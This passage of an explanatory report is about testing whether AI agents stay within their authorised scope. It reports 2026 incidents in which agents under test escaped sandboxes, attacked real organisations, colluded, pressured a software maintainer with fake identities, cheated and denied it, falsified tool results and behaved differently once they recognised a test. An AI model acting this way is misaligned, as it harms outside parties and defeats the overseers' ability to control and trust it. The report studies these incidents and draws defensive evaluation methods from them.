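The airline's loss also depends on what the attacker obtains. If $n_j$ is the number of attempts at goal $j$, $p_j$ the chance that each succeeds and $\ell_j$ the loss from a success, the expected loss is

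$$L = \sum_j n_j\,p_j\,\ell_j$$

Security tests estimate $p_j$. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Averaging their success rates treats the tasks as equally serious. An airline should report results for each goal separately, because a rare leak of every passenger's card details could cost more than hundreds of wrong refunds.

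Real attackers may also know less than the ones in the tests. Participants in the Gray Swan competition could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the participants had only a few weeks and shared $40,000 in prizes, and a better-funded attacker might find more successful attacks. The rates also include all of the beginners' failed attempts, which lower them.

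Safeguards outside the model, such as payment limits and human approval, can reduce the loss from a successful attack, but researchers have tested many of them poorly. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack, and only 278 (42%) came with a direct test. If the airline relies on staff to approve refunds above 200 euros, its evaluators should include attacks that split a larger refund into several below that limit.

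## How can a test show that an agent stays within its task?

An agent can go beyond its task even when no attacker misleads it. Suppose the refund agent needs a supervisor's approval to pay 250 euros and nobody replies. It might split the payment into two of 125 euros, or log in with a password a supervisor left in a shared file. The passenger receives the right amount in both cases, but the agent has left its scope, which is the set of actions, data and systems the airline has authorised for the task.

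Testing an agent can cause real harm because the agent takes actions during the test. If the test copy of the payment system is still connected to the real one, a bad run can send real money to a stranger. Testing the drafting assistant doesn't prepare evaluators for this risk, because it only produces letters, and they can throw away the bad ones. Evaluators of agents therefore have to measure how often the agent leaves its scope and check that the test environment contains it when it does. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations.

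### Three tests that reached real systems

All three tests measured hacking skills. The agent had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks, when the agents got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

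METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report on the same investigation, estimates that 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

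OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary cause of the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models with access. Anthropic later raised the number of incidents from three to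 four, all in tests built by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also broke into a real website during Irregular's tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

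| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Absent according to the prompt, open in fact | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards off or missing | Filters against dangerous hacking, production system prompt and harness, automatic review, monitoring of the models' reasoning | The filters and monitoring that come with released models | Developers' filters against dangerous hacking; no live monitoring designed for the test |
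| Real-world effect | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Models broke into three organisations | No evidence of resulting harm |
| Discovery | Alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Review that began on 23 July; the earliest incidents date from April | Alert on 28 July; the activity began on 25 July |

### Why these figures are not deployment rates

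The testers removed safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, and set unusually hard tasks. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

A rough estimate of the rate in deployment needs three quantities:

$$v_{\text{deployed}} \approx o \times v_{\text{test}} \times m$$

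Here $o$ is the share of real tasks that offer a similar opportunity to overstep, $v_{\text{test}}$ is the violation rate when every task offers one, and $m$ is the share of violations that remain once safeguards are on. If one task in 500 offers the opportunity, the agent takes it 40% of the time, and safeguards remove 99% of violations, the estimated rate is 8 violations per million tasks.

The hundredfold reduction may not apply to other agents. An airline that builds a refund agent with its own harness and instructions, rather than ChatGPT's, would have to measure $m$ for that agent.

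OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitors while investigating this incident, so they may do worse on new kinds of behaviour.

### Writing the scope down

AISI's prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the prompt didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI still counted two of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned, because they involved real outside accounts and services and the task didn't require them.

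A written scope needs a rule for everything it doesn't list. For the refund agent, it could read:

- The agent may read this passenger's booking and the fare conditions, cancel this booking, and refund up to 200 euros to the original card.
- It needs a supervisor's approval for a larger refund, including one paid in parts.
- It may not use anyone else's login, open other passengers' bookings or write to anyone except the passenger and the supervisor.
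- For any other action, it has to ask first.

The grader should use the same rules that the agent receives. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the agent can guess the rules. Some rules should be obvious, though. For example, AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need an instruction against deceiving people. An evaluator can run the same tasks with the full list of rules and with the airline's ordinary instructions. An agent that oversteps only with the ordinary instructions needs clearer rules, but a longer list alone won't improve one that oversteps with both.

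### Tasks in which overstepping would help

To show that an agent stays within its task, a test needs to include work that the agent can't finish, or can finish only slowly, unless it breaks the rules. A refund agent that receives only easy requests, for example, has no reason to look for a supervisor's password.

Of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym runs, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during it. Some were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents in other AISI runs overstepped even with instructions that would have worked, so difficulty doesn't fully explain why agents overstep.

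To measure the effect of difficulty, an evaluator can prepare each task in four versions: solvable or unsolvable, with or without a visible forbidden shortcut. In the unsolvable versions, the agent passes if it stops and explains why. The evaluator also needs the solvable versions to detect agents that avoid overstepping only by giving up on every task.

### Two scope tests that disagree

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure whether models go beyond their permitted targets when facing hard or impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

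By contrast, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra engaged in supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people install.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI has been training models to stop when a task is broken, so Astra may have learned to handle situations like the Hugging Face incident without becoming equally careful elsewhere. Ability could also contribute, because a weaker model may not know how to carry out a supply-chain attack. To separate willingness from skill, evaluators should report attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

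A third set of results comes from OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary internal coding tasks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. That is about 6 and 13 per 10,000 if both models did the same tasks, and the gap is too large to be chance. But Astra had more flags for searching for credentials, so an airline that keeps passwords in shared files might be worse off with Astra even though it had fewer flags overall.

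Each of these tests supports a claim only about the kind of task it contains, so together they don't show that either model stays within scope in general. The airline would need tasks that involve refunds, approvals and passengers' data.

### Misunderstanding or knowing violation

An agent can attack a real company because its prompt called everything a simulation, or it can know the company is real and continue the attack anyway. Better instructions might be enough to fix the first fault, but not the second.

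In four runs among Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real each time, but this never led it to stop. In another run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

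Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the early part of each run, when the models were acting on false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had better information. The Hugging Face incident shows knowing violations more clearly. METR describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Other agents found the same message board and declined to take part.

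The newest Claude model behaved best, but each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. A controlled test would show every model the same sign at the same point. For example, the refund agent could find a working login, and after the agent first uses it, the system could show a notice that the login belongs to a named supervisor. The evaluator would then record whether the agent stops, reports the problem or continues, and how many more actions it takes.

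Evaluators can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. AISI found cheating, defined as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action in pursuit of the task's goal, in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity runs and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit the cheating when questioned afterwards.

Transcripts are better evidence, but agents may be able to tamper with them. METR found that agents had falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Evaluators need a separate log for payments and messages, and it should therefore also record every outside contact, including failed attempts. They can compare this log with the agent's written reasoning to learn what the agent did and, less reliably, what it knew at the time.

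### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the refund agent completes 100 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $v$, the chance of that result is $(1-v)^{100}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result over $n$ runs, at 95% confidence, is

$$v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An agent that commits no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3%, which would mean overstepping 300 times in 10,000 requests. The same limit applies to OpenAI's result of 0% for Astra. The true rate could be as high as nearly 6% if the test had 50 cases, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

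In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. The other five models had 44 runs between them, about nine each, and committed no violations. Finding no violations in nine runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 28%.

The formula also requires independent runs. If the 100 runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 10 times, and the correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, they carry about as much information as

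$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 18$$

independent runs, which raises the limit to about 15%. More scenarios would help more than more repeats.

Runs can also influence one another. At AISI, an agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left behind. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, so the 10 with violations don't give a reliable violation rate. The 700 attackers at OpenAI acted even less independently and can't be counted as 700 separate decisions.

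Finally, the test runs must give the agent an opportunity to overstep. If one ordinary request in 500 offers a forbidden shortcut, a test of 100 ordinary requests has an 82% chance of including no such shortcut. For the same reason, Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 don't show how often Claude would attack a real system if it found one.

### Checking that the test is sealed

Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that the test environment had internet access until they reviewed the runs. Evaluators can check for this beforehand by trying to contact an outside server they own from inside the environment. If anything reaches the server, the environment isn't sealed.

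The check also has to cover indirect routes. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal software installation service that could reach the internet. Many agents shared this service, so they could also use it to communicate with each other. For the refund agent, the evaluator should check what every connected tool can reach, including the email and payment services.

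In both Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's incident at Irregular, the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. Test designers can avoid this by using web addresses that end in ".example", which nobody can register. They can also use email accounts that belong to the airline and card numbers that no bank has issued.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. Under the company's new rules, staff should pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

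AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovery, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Faster detection would have helped more than a faster response. An evaluator can measure the speed of both by planting a harmless violation, such as a message to a forbidden address that the evaluator owns, and timing how long staff take to notice it and then to stop the run.

### Simulation, and agents that recognise a test

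Evaluators can protect outsiders by simulating the test's entire environment. Live tests can show how an agent behaves towards real websites and people, but a scope test deliberately tempts the agent to break rules, so a failure could harm someone else. A simulation also lets the evaluator repeat the same temptation hundreds of times.

Its main weakness is that an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which the agent takes the situation for a test, $v_T$ its violation rate in those runs, and $v_R$ its rate when it takes the situation for real. The test then measures

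$$v_{\text{measured}} = r\,v_T + (1-r)\,v_R$$

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test runs as tests. If it oversteps its task in 1% of those runs and 11% of the others, the evaluator measures a rate of 2%, although the rate that matters in deployment is 11%. A test can also overestimate the rate, because an agent that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. If the agent overstepped in 11% of the runs it recognised as tests and 1% of the others, the measured rate would be 10% and the real rate 1%.

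Evidence from 2026 shows that agents can learn a lot about their tests. AISI placed OpenClaw in a sealed environment and took steps to hide its location. The agent still identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, and it worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. At OpenAI, agents read the ExploitGym paper and reasoned at length about the scorer.

Agents also can't reliably tell whether an environment is real. While on the real internet, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems it had reached as proof that the environment was staged. AISI could not establish when the agents in its own incident understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

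Sorting runs by what the agent wrote about its situation gives a first estimate of $v_T$ and $v_R$, but the comparison isn't fair, because the scenarios that look most artificial may differ in other ways, and an agent may recognise a test without writing that it has. A better design randomly assigns half of the runs to include an obvious sign of a test, such as a passenger called "Test User 7", and the other half to use realistic names and dates, with everything else the same. If the violation rates differ, the agent's behaviour depends on that sign, and the realistic half is the better guide to deployment. If the rates are the same, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised both halves as tests.

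Some live testing will still be necessary, because no simulation includes every website or every reaction from a real person. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The airline could let its agent read real fare pages while blocking every message and payment that would leave the test.
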